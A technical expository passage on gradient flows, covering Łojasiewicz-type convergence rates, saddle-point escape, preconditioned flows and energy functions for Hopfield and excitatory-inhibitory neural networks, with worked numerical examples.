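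*An Elegant Analytical Resolution of the Sprott-Zeraoulia Conjecture* (2026) applies this to flows in three variables whose right-hand sides are quadratic polynomials with a symmetric matrix of first derivatives. The symmetry makes such a flow the gradient flow of a polynomial of degree at most three. Polynomials are analytic, so every bounded trajectory has finite length and converges to a single equilibrium. Quadratic flows in three variables can be chaotic, but the symmetry rules this out.

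Energies that are not analytic may satisfy a weaker form of the inequality. Kurdyka (1998) replaced the power of u with a general increasing function φ and required the slope of φ(E − E(p)) to be at least 1 near p. The function E = e^(−1/x²) fails the original inequality at zero for every ρ < 1. It satisfies Kurdyka's version with φ(s) = 1/√(ln(1/s)), because φ(E) = |x|, which has slope 1 away from zero. Its gradient flow converges to zero, but a state that starts at x = 1 is still at 0.2 after a million time units.

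Convex energies, whose graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, need no such inequality for convergence. The flow of a convex energy never increases the distance from x to any minimum p, so a bounded trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to p converges to it. Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues construct a twice-differentiable convex function of two variables that violates even Kurdyka's version in *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz inequalities and applications*. Both inequalities are therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

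The path-length argument needs an extra step for the ball with friction, because the ball's total energy momentarily stops falling at each turning point. *On damped second-order gradient systems* (Bégout, Bolte and Jendoubi, 2014) adds a small multiple of ∇E(x)·ẋ to the total energy. On any bounded region, this modified energy strictly decreases unless the ball is at rest at a critical point, so the argument applies. For an analytic E, every bounded motion of the ball converges to a single critical point.

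A trajectory that converges may still spiral on its way in, like those of the smooth bowl mentioned earlier. If the energy is analytic, the path always approaches its limit from a definite direction, as René Thom conjectured and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved. *Non-Sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture* (Gruen, 2024) gives a smooth non-analytic energy whose trajectory has finite length and reaches the origin, but spirals with an angle that grows like log(log(1/r)) at distance r from the origin. Starting from r = ½, the state must come within about 10⁻¹⁶¹ of the origin to complete one full turn, so no simulation or device would show the spiral.

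### How fast the energy falls

Wilson, in *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization*, remarks that essentially all convergence proofs in optimisation take the same form: they present a Lyapunov function and show that it decreases. To get a speed as well, the proof has to say how quickly it decreases, and the Łojasiewicz inequality does that. Substituting it into the descent identity gives

du/dt = −‖∇E‖² ≤ −c² u^(2ρ).

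For ρ = ½ the right-hand side is proportional to u, so u falls at least as fast as e^(−c²t). For ρ between ½ and 1, the inequality integrates to

u(t) ≤ [u₀^(1−2ρ) + (2ρ−1)c² t]^(−1/(2ρ−1)),

which falls like t^(−1/(2ρ−1)). The bound on the remaining path length then gives the distance to the limit, which falls like t^(−(1−ρ)/(2ρ−1)). *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) states both rates for non-negative analytic functions.

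We can check the formula on the energy x⁴. Its slope has size 4|x|³ = 4u^(3/4), so ρ = ¾ and c = 4. Starting from x = 1, the formula gives u ≤ 1/(1 + 8t)². The exact solution given earlier, x = 1/√(1 + 8t), has u = x⁴ = 1/(1 + 8t)², so it meets the bound exactly. More generally, xᵏ has ρ = 1 − 1/k, so energies with flatter bottoms have larger ρ and decay more slowly.

| Energy | ρ | Energy falls like | Time for x to go from 1 to 0.1 | Time for x to go from 1 to 0.01 |
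| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² | 1/2 | e^(−4t) | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| x⁴ | 3/4 | t^(−2) | 12 | 1,250 |
| x⁶ | 5/6 | t^(−3/2) | 417 | 4.2 million |

When the energy is x⁶, it is only 10⁻⁶ at x = 0.1. A user who cares about the energy can stop there, but one who needs x to within 0.01 of the minimum must wait ten thousand times as long.

These one-variable examples also give the slowest convergence possible for their φ. Bégout and colleagues show that in any number of variables the distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as in a one-variable gradient flow built from the same φ. For the power version of the inequality, that flow's energy is proportional to a power of the distance, like the energies in the table.

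They also show that, for a broad class of twice-differentiable energies that includes the analytic ones, no exponent below ½ can occur at a critical point. A gradient flow on such an energy therefore converges no faster than exponentially. Convergence can be faster when the energy has a sharper minimum. On |x|^(3/2), where ρ = ⅓, the state starting at 1 reaches zero after 4/3 time units and stops.

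The exponent is seldom known beforehand, and *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* notes that users generally estimate it from the behaviour near the limit. The rates also apply only once the state is close enough to its limit for the inequality to hold, and they do not bound the time it takes to get there.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A guarantee from the very start needs the inequality to hold everywhere. Let E* be the lowest value of the energy. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every state x,

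½‖∇E(x)‖² ≥ μ(E(x) − E*).

This is the Łojasiewicz inequality with ρ = ½ and c = √(2μ), measured from the global minimum. It gives

E(x(t)) − E* ≤ e^(−2μt) (E(x₀) − E*)

from any start. It also excludes every wrong resting place, because a state with zero slope must have E = E*. Boundedness comes free: the whole path from x₀ has length at most √(2(E(x₀) − E*)/μ), so the state converges to a global minimum and cannot run away. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace the condition to a 1963 paper by Polyak, published in the same year as Łojasiewicz's inequality. They also show that it is weaker than the other conditions that researchers had since proposed for the same purpose.

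The best-known energies that satisfy it are the strongly convex ones, which have exactly one minimum and whose Hessian eigenvalues are all at least some μ > 0 at every state. The energy of the 2×2 example is strongly convex with μ = 1, the smaller of its two curvatures, so the energy gap is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as e^(−2t). It shrinks at exactly that rate from a start displaced from (1,1) along the direction (1,−1). From the origin the gap is 3e^(−6t), because that start lies along the direction with curvature 3. The guarantee depends on the smallest curvature, so a single shallow direction slows the worst case for the whole system.

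The condition covers more than strong convexity:

- The gutter E = x₁² in the plane satisfies it with μ = 2, although its minima form a line. So does any least-squares problem ‖Ax − b‖², even when there are more unknowns than equations.
- Karimi and colleagues give the one-variable energy x² + 3sin²x, which satisfies it although it curves downwards between about x = 0.96 and x = 2.19. They use μ = 1/32. The largest constant that works is about 0.175, so the state converges considerably faster than their constant guarantees.

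The double well does not satisfy the condition, because its saddle is a critical point above the lowest energy. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep feedforward networks do not satisfy it either, because their training losses have critical points that are not optimal. A local version of the condition still holds near the minima and applies to the last phase of settling.

*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) shows that, for an energy with continuous second derivatives, the local condition is equivalent to a geometric one. The minima near the point must form a smooth surface (possibly a single point or a curve), and the energy must curve upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. For example, the minima of the circular trough E = ¼(r² − 1)² form the circle r = 1, and the curvature is zero along the circle and 2 across it. A state near the circle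 converges exponentially to the nearest point on it, with the energy falling roughly as e^(−4t). The Mexican hat also has a circle of minima, but the curvature across it is zero.

Rebjock and Boumal list several common reasons why minima form a surface. A model with more parameters than data points usually has a surface of perfect fits. A symmetry of the task turns one minimum into many, as does a redundant description, such as writing a matrix Y as a product LRᵀ. None of these slows the final approach, provided the energy curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the surface. The starting state determines which minimum the system reaches.

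### Almost every start avoids the saddles

For general energies, a system that converges to one critical point may still stop at a saddle. In the double well, this happens only from starts on the line x = 0. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* for gradient descent, the version of gradient flow that moves in finite steps. If the energy has continuous second derivatives, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the steps are short enough, then a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, which includes maxima with downward curvature.

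The proof starts close to the saddle, where a classical theorem shows that the states which stay nearby for ever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, like the line x = 0 in the plane. Such a surface has measure zero. Any start that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of steps. Running the rule backwards k times from the surface gives the starts that land on it after k steps. With short steps the rule can run backwards smoothly, and a smooth map turns a set of measure zero into another one. The sets for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on still have measure zero when combined. The same argument is simpler for the continuous flow, because a flow can always run backwards. Du, Lee and colleagues, whose work on slow escapes comes up below, describe the result for flows as classical.

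The theorem has conditions that matter in use.

The state has to converge in the first place, which is what bounded level sets and the Łojasiewicz inequality are for.

The initial state has to be random. Many systems start from a fixed reset state such as zero, and in the double well x = 0 lies exactly on the line that leads to the saddle. In theory, a tiny random offset is enough to avoid the saddle.

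The saddles have to be strict, meaning that the energy curves downward in at least one direction at each saddle. For example, the energy x³ + x⁴ in one variable grows in both directions and has its only minimum at x = −¾, but its first and second derivatives are both zero at x = 0. Every start with x > 0, which is half of all starts, converges to zero even though zero is not a minimum.

Later papers relaxed other assumptions. Lee and colleagues' proof allowed at most countably many saddles, since a union of uncountably many sets of measure zero need not have measure zero. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) handles continuous families of strict saddles by showing that countably many small balls cover them all. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to methods that update one block of variables at a time and several other first-order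 methods, and *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows steps up to twice as long under an extra condition.

### Passing a saddle takes time

Avoiding a saddle in the limit is compatible with spending a very long time near it. In the double well the x-coordinate obeys ẋ = x − x³, and the time to get from a to b has a closed form:

t = ln(b/√(1−b²)) − ln(a/√(1−a²)).

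The state takes 3.0 time units to reach 0.9 from 0.1, 5.3 from 0.01, and 14.5 from 10⁻⁶. Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds ln 10, or about 2.3, time units. At a general strict saddle, the added time is ln 10 divided by the size of the negative eigenvalue, so the state takes longer to leave a saddle that curves down only slightly.

A single saddle slows the system only mildly, because the delay grows logarithmically as the starting value of x approaches zero. If that value is uniformly random between −1 and 1, the chance that it lies within 10⁻⁶ of zero is one in a million, and even from 10⁻⁶ the state passes the saddle in 14.5 time units.

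Escape can become very slow when the state has to pass many saddles in sequence. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs an energy for which this happens. Two saddles are enough to show the mechanism. Near the first, the energy is −γx₁² + Lx₂², with L > γ > 0, so under gradient flow x₁ grows like e^(2γt) while x₂ shrinks like e^(−2Lt). If x₁ takes time t₁ to carry the state away, x₂ has by then shrunk by a factor of e^(2Lt₁). At the second saddle x₂ has to grow, at the rate 2γ, and merely undoing the earlier shrinkage takes another (L/γ)t₁. The total time to get past the second saddle is therefore at least (1 + L/γ)t₁.

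A third coordinate shrinks during both passages and has further to grow back, so the total time is again multiplied by at least 1 + L/γ. The same happens at each later saddle, up to the d-th. With the values in the proof, L = 2.72 and γ = 1, the factor is at least 3.72 per saddle. At that rate, escaping ten saddles takes about 136,000 times as long as escaping the first.

Du and colleagues smooth the joins between the regions and reflect the construction so that it works for a starting point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. They prove that, with probability one, gradient descent stays a fixed distance away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. In their simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, the energy levels off at each saddle before falling again, and these flat stretches lengthen by a constant factor from one saddle to the next. A variant that adds a small random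 displacement when the slope is small spends about the same time at each saddle, and they prove that it reaches a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, argues that gradient descent can take exponential time to escape saddles even on a non-pathological function of two variables.

The theorem of Du and colleagues concerns the worst case. Their energy arranges the saddles so that each one shrinks the coordinate along which the state must escape the next. The minima lie outside the cube of starting states, and Du and colleagues left open whether the slowdown persists when a minimum lies inside it. They mention one problem, computing the square root of a matrix, where gradient descent provably stays away from the saddles from a reasonable random start. The theorem therefore shows that smoothness and strict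 saddles alone do not guarantee fast settling, but it does not show how often the energies of real tasks contain such chains of saddles.

When the energy stays flat for a long time, the system may have settled at a minimum or may be moving slowly near a saddle. A small random push can distinguish a nondegenerate minimum from a strict saddle. The displacement shrinks at the minimum and almost always grows exponentially at the saddle. In the double well, a state displaced sideways from the saddle by 0.001 reaches x = 0.9 in 7.6 time units.

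## Preconditioned flows

Shallow directions and saddles can make plain gradient flow slow. A preconditioned flow, ẋ = −M(x)∇E(x), lets a designer change the motion without changing the energy. By the chain rule,

dE/dt = ∇Eᵀẋ = −∇EᵀM∇E.

The right-hand side is never positive, and when M is positive definite, the right-hand side is zero only where ∇E is zero. Some systems have this form although nobody chose a matrix for them, and the best-known is the continuous Hopfield network.

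### What a positive definite matrix changes

A positive definite matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, so M∇E = 0 exactly where ∇E = 0. The equilibria are therefore the critical points of E, as under plain gradient flow.

Preconditioning also leaves the stability of the equilibria unchanged, because the barrier argument still holds. The convergence proof requires the energy to fall at some minimum rate in the shell around the minimum. It does so because the smallest eigenvalue of a continuous positive definite M has a positive lower bound on that shell. The asymptotically stable equilibria are still the minima that are isolated as critical points. For analytic energies, the path-length argument behind Absil and Kurdyka's result also holds. A saddle keeps its number of escape directions, because the matrix MH, which governs the motion near a critical point with Hessian H, has as many negative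 eigenvalues as H.

Preconditioning does change the flow's speeds, paths and basins. In the double well E = ¼(x² − 1)² + ½y², let M = [[1, ½], [½, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5. Under plain gradient flow, the state (0.1, 1) ends at (1, 0), because x never changes sign. With this M, the slope in the y-direction also pushes x to the left. The initial x-velocity is 0.099 − 0.5 ≈ −0.4, so the state crosses x = 0 after about a quarter of a time unit and settles at (−1, 0). Near the saddle, M turns the boundary between the basins from the line x = 0 to about x = 0.27y.

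The basin estimate from sublevel sets still holds, because it relies only on E decreasing along trajectories. For any positive definite M(x), all states with x > 0 and energy below ¼ converge to (1, 0).

A matrix that changes with time needs an extra condition. Ridenhour and Ridenhour study this case because, in models of evolution, M holds the genetic variances and covariances of a population's traits, which change over the generations. Their theorem on asymptotic stability requires the integral of the smallest eigenvalue of M(t) over all future time to be infinite. Their counterexample amounts to descent on (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² with M(t) = diag((t+1)⁻², (t+1)⁻¹). This matrix is positive definite at every moment, but its smallest eigenvalue, (t+1)⁻², decays so fast that its integral is only 1. The coordinate y converges to 1, while x covers only 86% of its initial distance to 1.

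### When the matrix is only semidefinite

A semidefinite matrix can stall the state in the same way without any dependence on time. Let

E = ½(x² + y²) and M = diag(1, x²).

This M is positive definite everywhere except on the line x = 0, where its second diagonal entry vanishes. The flow is ẋ = −x, ẏ = −x²y. From (1, 1), x decays as e^(−t), and y stops falling appreciably once x is small. The state converges to about (0, 0.61), where the gradient is about (0, 0.61). Every point on the line x = 0 is an equilibrium, but only the origin is a critical point of E, so a user who assumes that the flow settles only at minima would get the wrong answer.

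A flow with a semidefinite matrix M still stops only where the gradient is zero, provided that M never sends a nonzero gradient to zero. Mangesius and Delvenne (2014), in *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, describe an example, a network whose members move towards one another's values until they agree. With two members, ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂, so the pair (0, 4) ends at (2, 2). Half the squared distance from agreement is a Lyapunov function for this flow, with M = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. This matrix sends the direction (1, 1) to zero, but the gradient is always a multiple of (1, −1), so the state cannot stop before it reaches agreement.

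The same motion is also the plain gradient flow of ½(x₁ − x₂)². Mangesius and Delvenne prove that a symmetric network of this kind descends every energy of the form ΣH(xᵢ) with H strictly convex, each with its own M. The flow alone therefore does not determine the energy.

The matrix can also be chosen to block a direction on purpose. Suppose the state must stay on the unit circle while it minimises its height y. The matrix M = I − nnᵀ, with n the outward unit vector, removes the part of the gradient that would push the state off the circle. The state slides round to the constrained minimum at (0, −1) and stops, although ∇E = (0, 1) there. Bressan, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria*, compute equilibria of fluids and plasmas with flows of this kind, which conserve one quantity while another decreases. They found that the decrease does not always continue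 to the constrained minimum, depending on which directions the matrix sends to zero. A matrix that blocks more directions than the conservation law requires can stop the state before it reaches that minimum.

### Equal rates on a narrow bowl

Preconditioning pays off most clearly on an energy with very unequal curvatures, such as

E = ½(100x² + y²).

Under plain gradient flow, x decays like e^(−100t) and y like e^(−t). Starting from (1, 1), x falls to 1% of its initial value in 0.046 time units, while y takes 4.6. The path therefore moves almost straight to the y-axis, then slowly along it toward the origin.

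The Hessian is H = diag(100, 1). With M = H⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 1), the flow becomes ẋ = −x, ẏ = −y, and the state moves in a straight line to the minimum. Convergence is no faster than before, because this M only slows x to the rate of y. Preconditioning helps when something limits the fastest rate, such as an amplifier's response time or a simulation's step size. If the limit is 100, plain gradient flow moves x at that rate but y only at a rate of 1. Choosing M = 100H⁻¹ = diag(1, 100) gives both coordinates a rate of 100, so y falls to 1% of its initial value in 0.046 time units, a hundred times sooner than under plain gradient flow.

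Near any nondegenerate minimum, the rates of approach are the eigenvalues of MH, and M = H⁻¹ makes them all equal to 1. But inverting a large Hessian takes a lot of computation, and away from the minima the inverse may not be positive definite. In the one-variable double well, M = 1/E″ gives ẋ = (x − x³)/(3x² − 1). At x = 0.1 the velocity is about −0.1, so the state moves uphill and converges to the local maximum at 0. Practical preconditioners therefore replace the inverse Hessian with a positive definite approximation.

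### Steepest descent by another ruler

When M is positive definite, its inverse G = M⁻¹ defines a Riemannian metric, which assigns the length √(vᵀGv) to a small displacement v and may vary from point to point. Among all small displacements of equal length in this metric, the one that lowers E the most points along −M∇E. The preconditioned flow is therefore steepest descent in this metric, and the energy falls at a rate equal to the squared speed in the same metric, dE/dt = −ẋᵀGẋ.

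Changing the variable also changes the metric that gradient descent uses. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, minimise (x − 1)² for positive x, starting at x = 2. Gradient descent in x gives x = 1 + e^(−2t). Gradient descent in √x gives x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8t)). Written in terms of x, the second flow is preconditioned with M = 4x. At t = 0.25, x is 1.61 under the first flow and 1.07 under the second, although the cost and the minimum are the same. Neither variable is a more natural choice than the other.

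Surace and colleagues use this to object to a common kind of theory in neuroscience, which posits a cost and derives the brain's dynamics from the cost's partial derivatives. In n variables, a metric has n(n+1)/2 entries that are free to vary with the state. We can predict from the cost alone where the system rests, but not its route or timing. The freedom in these entries is useful to an engineer, though, who can choose them when building the system.

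An older algorithm turns out to make that choice implicitly. The difference-of-convex algorithm minimises f = g − h, where g and h are both convex. At each step it replaces h with its tangent plane at the current state and minimises the convex function that remains, so the next state satisfies ∇g(xₖ₊₁) = ∇h(xₖ). Niu (2026), in *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm*, studies a damped version in which ∇g moves only part of the way towards its new value. As the steps shrink, the states follow the flow

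∇²g(x)ẋ = −∇f(x).

This is the preconditioned flow of f with M = (∇²g)⁻¹, so the Hessian of g acts as the ruler.

The split of f into g and h is not unique, because adding the same convex function to both leaves f unchanged. Niu's example is a double well in each of two coordinates, f = ¼(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) − ½(x₁² + x₂²), where g is the quartic part plus ½q₁x₁² + ½q₂x₂². Each coordinate then obeys (3xᵢ² + qᵢ)ẋᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ³. With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 4, a state at (½, ½) starts with velocities of 0.21 and 0.08, so it leaves the diagonal. Near the minimum (1, 1), the two coordinates converge at rates of 0.5 and 0.29. If the Hessian of g at a minimum is proportional to that of f, all directions converge at the same rate. Niu also shows that these rates can never exceed 1 and that an unnecessarily large g slows the flow. The rates provide a rigorous criterion for comparing splits, which had been lacking.

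### The continuous Hopfield network

In the continuous version of Hopfield's network, Montanari and colleagues write the dynamics as τẋ = −Dx + WΦ(x) + Bu. For neuron i, with bᵢ standing for its constant external input,

τẋᵢ = −dᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ WᵢⱼΦ(xⱼ) + bᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the neuron's internal potential, Φ(xᵢ) is its output, dᵢ > 0 is the rate at which the potential leaks away, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and τ sets the time scale. The function Φ is increasing, as the hyperbolic tangent is. The energy is

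E(x) = −½ Σᵢⱼ WᵢⱼΦ(xᵢ)Φ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ (dᵢxᵢ − bᵢ)Φ(xᵢ) − Σᵢ dᵢ∫₀^(xᵢ) Φ(w)dw.

To find the slope in xᵢ, differentiate term by term. If W is symmetric, the double sum contributes −Φ′(xᵢ) Σⱼ WᵢⱼΦ(xⱼ). The middle term contributes dᵢΦ(xᵢ) + (dᵢxᵢ − bᵢ)Φ′(xᵢ), and the integral contributes −dᵢΦ(xᵢ), which cancels the first part of the middle term. What remains has a common factor:

∂E/∂xᵢ = Φ′(xᵢ)[dᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ WᵢⱼΦ(xⱼ) − bᵢ] = −τΦ′(xᵢ)ẋᵢ.

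The bracket is the negative of the right-hand side of the network's equation. Solving for the velocity gives ẋ = −M∇E with M = (1/τ)diag(1/Φ′(xᵢ)), and multiplying each slope by its velocity gives

dE/dt = −τ Σᵢ Φ′(xᵢ)ẋᵢ².

Montanari and colleagues instead give the energy's rate of change as −(1/τ) Σᵢ dᵢΦ′(xᵢ)ẋᵢ², which does not follow from their equation and energy. For example, a single unconnected neuron with τ = 1, d = 2 and no input obeys ẋ = −2x. Its energy has slope 2xΦ′(x), so the energy changes at the rate −4x²Φ′(x). The formula derived here gives this rate, but the printed one gives double. Both are negative or zero, so the conclusion that the energy never rises still holds.

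The matrix depends on the choice of variable, as in the square-root example. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) writes the energy as a function of the potentials and obtains the metric diag(Φ′). *Hopfield Neural Network Flow* (2019) uses the outputs as variables, so the flow is −diag(Φ′) times the gradient, up to the factor 1/τ. The metric for the outputs is therefore the inverse of diag(Φ′), but the motion is the same. *Hopfield neural networks as port-Hamiltonian and gradient systems* (2026) also uses the outputs and adds that sigmoid-type outputs stay in a bounded region. LaSalle's theorem requires bounded trajectories, and if Φ is also analytic, as tanh is, each trajectory converges to a single equilibrium.

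The smallest network with a memory has two neurons that excite each other. Let Φ = tanh, τ = 1, both leaks equal 1, no input, and a weight of 2 in each direction:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2tanh(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 2tanh(x₁).

At an equilibrium the two potentials must be equal, with x = 2tanh(x). The solutions are 0 and ±1.915. At the origin the energy is 0 and its Hessian is [[1, −2], [−2, 1]], with eigenvalues −1 and 3, so the origin is a saddle. The other two equilibria, (1.915, 1.915) and (−1.915, −1.915), are minima with energy −0.65. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0 separates their basins. The network stores the pattern "both neurons agree", once with positive and once with negative outputs, and it can repair a state in which they disagree:

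| Time | x₁ | x₂ | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.21 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 1.76 | −0.65 |

The neuron with the weaker potential changes sign within half a time unit. The other one dips, and then both grow together.

The preconditioning matrix speeds up convergence in this network. At the minima the outputs are close to their limits, so Φ′ is only 0.083 and the energy is nearly flat, with curvatures of 0.069 and 0.097. Plain gradient flow would converge at rates equal to these curvatures. The matrix multiplies them by 1/Φ′, about 12, which raises the rates to 0.83 and 1.17.

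The preconditioned form breaks down where Φ′ = 0, because the factor 1/Φ′ does not exist there. For a rectified linear unit, this happens at every negative potential. An unconnected unit of this kind with input 1 obeys ẋ = −x + 1, and its energy is 0 for all x < 0. A state that starts at −1 therefore moves for 0.69 time units before its energy starts to fall. It still converges to the minimum at x = 1, but the points it passes through with x < 0 are critical points of E and not equilibria. Montanari and colleagues therefore require Φ′ > 0 when they equate critical points with equilibria.

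### Which flows have this form

Given a flow and a Lyapunov function for it, one can ask whether a matrix M always connects them. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems, and systems*, answer yes if M need not be symmetric. Their theorem assumes a Lyapunov function V whose critical points are all nondegenerate. Wherever ∇V ≠ 0, the flow then has the form ẋ = L(x)∇V(x) with vᵀLv ≤ 0 for every vector v, and the converse holds as well. They call these linear-gradient systems. With f for the velocity and g for ∇V, one matrix that works is

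L = [fgᵀ − gfᵀ + (f·g)I] / ‖g‖².

Multiplying the matrix by g gives f. Its first two terms form an antisymmetric matrix, which moves the state along a level set of the energy V. The last term is a multiple of the identity and moves the state in the direction of steepest descent. Any flow with such a Lyapunov function is therefore steepest descent at a variable speed combined with motion along the level sets of V.

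The ball with friction is a simple case. With position x₁, velocity x₂, friction coefficient α and potential energy U, it moves according to ẋ = L∇V, where V = ½x₂² + U(x₁) is its total energy and L = [[0, 1], [−1, −α]]. L is antisymmetric without friction, so the ball conserves its energy. Friction makes L negative semidefinite, but L is still not symmetric, and no symmetric matrix could make the ball swing back and forth.

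Requiring M to be symmetric is a stronger condition. Surace and colleagues note that if the energy falls strictly everywhere except at the equilibrium, a valid metric M always exists away from the equilibrium but may not exist at it. Their example is the flow ẋ = −x with the energy x⁴, whose slope is 4x³. M would then have to be 1/(4x²), which is infinite at the equilibrium. Changing the energy to x² fixes this, giving M = ½.

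The flow ẋ = −x − y, ẏ = x − y spirals into the origin, and ½(x² + y²) falls strictly along it, but it is not a preconditioned gradient flow for any smooth energy and any positive definite M that is continuous at the origin. Near an equilibrium, the velocity of a preconditioned gradient flow is approximately −MH times the displacement, where H is the Hessian of the energy. Because M is positive definite and H is symmetric, MH has only real eigenvalues, but the spiral has eigenvalues −1 ± i. Ringing as a device settles is therefore evidence that the device is not a preconditioned gradient flow in the variables measured.

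A designer may want sideways motion, along the contours of the energy. In *TANGO*, Eliasof, Haber and Schönlieb (2025) build a graph neural network (a network that passes information between linked data points) whose state follows ẋ = −α∇V + βT, where T is perpendicular to ∇V. The network learns both V and T from data. The sideways term does not change the energy, which still falls at the rate α‖∇V‖². They prove that, for a suitable T, the sum equals the Newton direction, −H⁻¹∇V. Unequal curvatures do not slow convergence along this direction near a minimum. On the bowl ½(100x² + y²) at the point (1, 1), the Newton direction is (−1, −1), which splits into a downhill part (−1.01, −0.01) and a sideways part (0.01, −0.99). Almost all the progress in y comes from the sideways part, which steepest descent leaves out.

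Eliasof and colleagues also point out that the state can keep moving where ∇V = 0, which lets it cross flat regions. At a strict minimum, however, any motion away raises the energy, so a system that has to stay at its solution needs a T that is zero there.

### Networks with asymmetric weights

The Hopfield derivation relies on W being symmetric. If Wᵢⱼ and Wⱼᵢ differ, the derivative of the double sum contains their average, while the flow contains Wᵢⱼ itself, so the bracket no longer matches the velocity. Weights in the brain are asymmetric. Under Dale's law, a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so if one neuron excites another that inhibits it in return, the two weights cannot be equal.

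Reversing one sign in the two-neuron example gives W = [[0, −2], [2, 0]], so the first neuron excites the second and the second inhibits the first. The eigenvalues of the flow at the origin are −1 ± 2i, so the state spirals and no energy with a symmetric M exists. The network still settles. Montanari and colleagues show that if the matrix A = W − D is diagonally stable, meaning that some diagonal matrix P with positive entries makes PA + AᵀP negative definite, then the network has exactly one equilibrium for every constant input, and every trajectory converges to it. Here P = I works, because A + Aᵀ = −2I.

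A short argument shows why the condition is enough when Φ has a slope between 0 and 1. Let x* be the equilibrium, let zᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ*, and let φᵢ be the difference between neuron i's output now and its output at rest. Take V = Σᵢ pᵢ∫₀^(zᵢ) φᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of P. Along the flow

τ dV/dt = Σᵢ pᵢφᵢ(−dᵢzᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφⱼ) ≤ φᵀPAφ = ½φᵀ(PA + AᵀP)φ.

The inequality holds because φᵢ has the same sign as zᵢ and is no larger in magnitude, so φᵢzᵢ ≥ φᵢ². The right-hand side is negative whenever any output differs from its resting value. This V guarantees that the network settles, but it cannot be a task's objective because its formula contains the unknown x*.

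A diagonally stable network's answer can depend on its input but not on its starting state, so the network cannot act as a memory that holds several answers for the same input. The mutually exciting pair, with A = [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], has two stable states and therefore cannot meet the condition, which it fails because A has an eigenvalue of +1.

### Descent for some neurons, ascent for others

Some asymmetric networks have an objective but do not minimise it. In *Minimax and Hamiltonian Dynamics of Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks* (1997), Seung, Richardson and colleagues studied networks with symmetric weights within the excitatory population, symmetric weights within the inhibitory population, and weights of opposite sign between the two. They found a function S for which every excitatory neuron moves in the direction that lowers S and every inhibitory neuron in the direction that raises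 it. The resting point is by design a saddle of S, lowest in the excitatory variables and highest in the inhibitory ones. Finding such a point is called a minimax problem.

The spiral above is a linear version. With S = ½x² + xy − ½y², it obeys ẋ = −∂S/∂x and ẏ = +∂S/∂y. From (1, 0), S falls from 0.5 to −0.02, climbs back above zero, and keeps oscillating as it dies away, so the objective S is not a Lyapunov function. The kinetic energy ½(ẋ² + ẏ²), which here equals e^(−2t), is a Lyapunov function. For networks, Seung and colleagues' Lyapunov function is the sum of a generalised kinetic energy, which is zero only at rest, and rS, where r is a positive constant that the analyst has to choose well. The Lyapunov function is now separate from the objective.

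They tested it on a competitive network, in which several excitatory neurons each excite themselves with strength a and all drive one inhibitory neuron that suppresses them. All the neurons have rectified linear outputs. Their conditions amount to a < 2 and a < 1 + τₓ/τᵧ, where τₓ and τᵧ are the time constants of excitation and inhibition. The conditions are also necessary for this network, since its resting points become unstable when the conditions fail. With equal time constants the limit is a = 2. If inhibition is four times slower than excitation, the limit drops to 1.25, because the late suppression can let the activity overshoot repeatedly. When a is below 1, the network has a single resting state, in which several neurons can stay active. When a is above 1, it may have several resting states, each with only one excitatory neuron active. Diagonal stability cannot cover a network with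 several resting states, because it always implies a single equilibrium.

Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, a paper first posted in December 2025, extend the idea to arbitrary weights by giving each neuron a cost of its own. They use the closely related model ẋ = −x + Φ(Wx + u), in which x holds the neurons' outputs, and derive the costs by treating the network as a proximal flow, a form of descent that suits constrained problems. Neuron i has the cost

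Eᵢ = −xᵢ(Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + ½Wᵢᵢxᵢ + uᵢ) + ∫₀^(xᵢ) Φᵢ⁻¹(s)ds.

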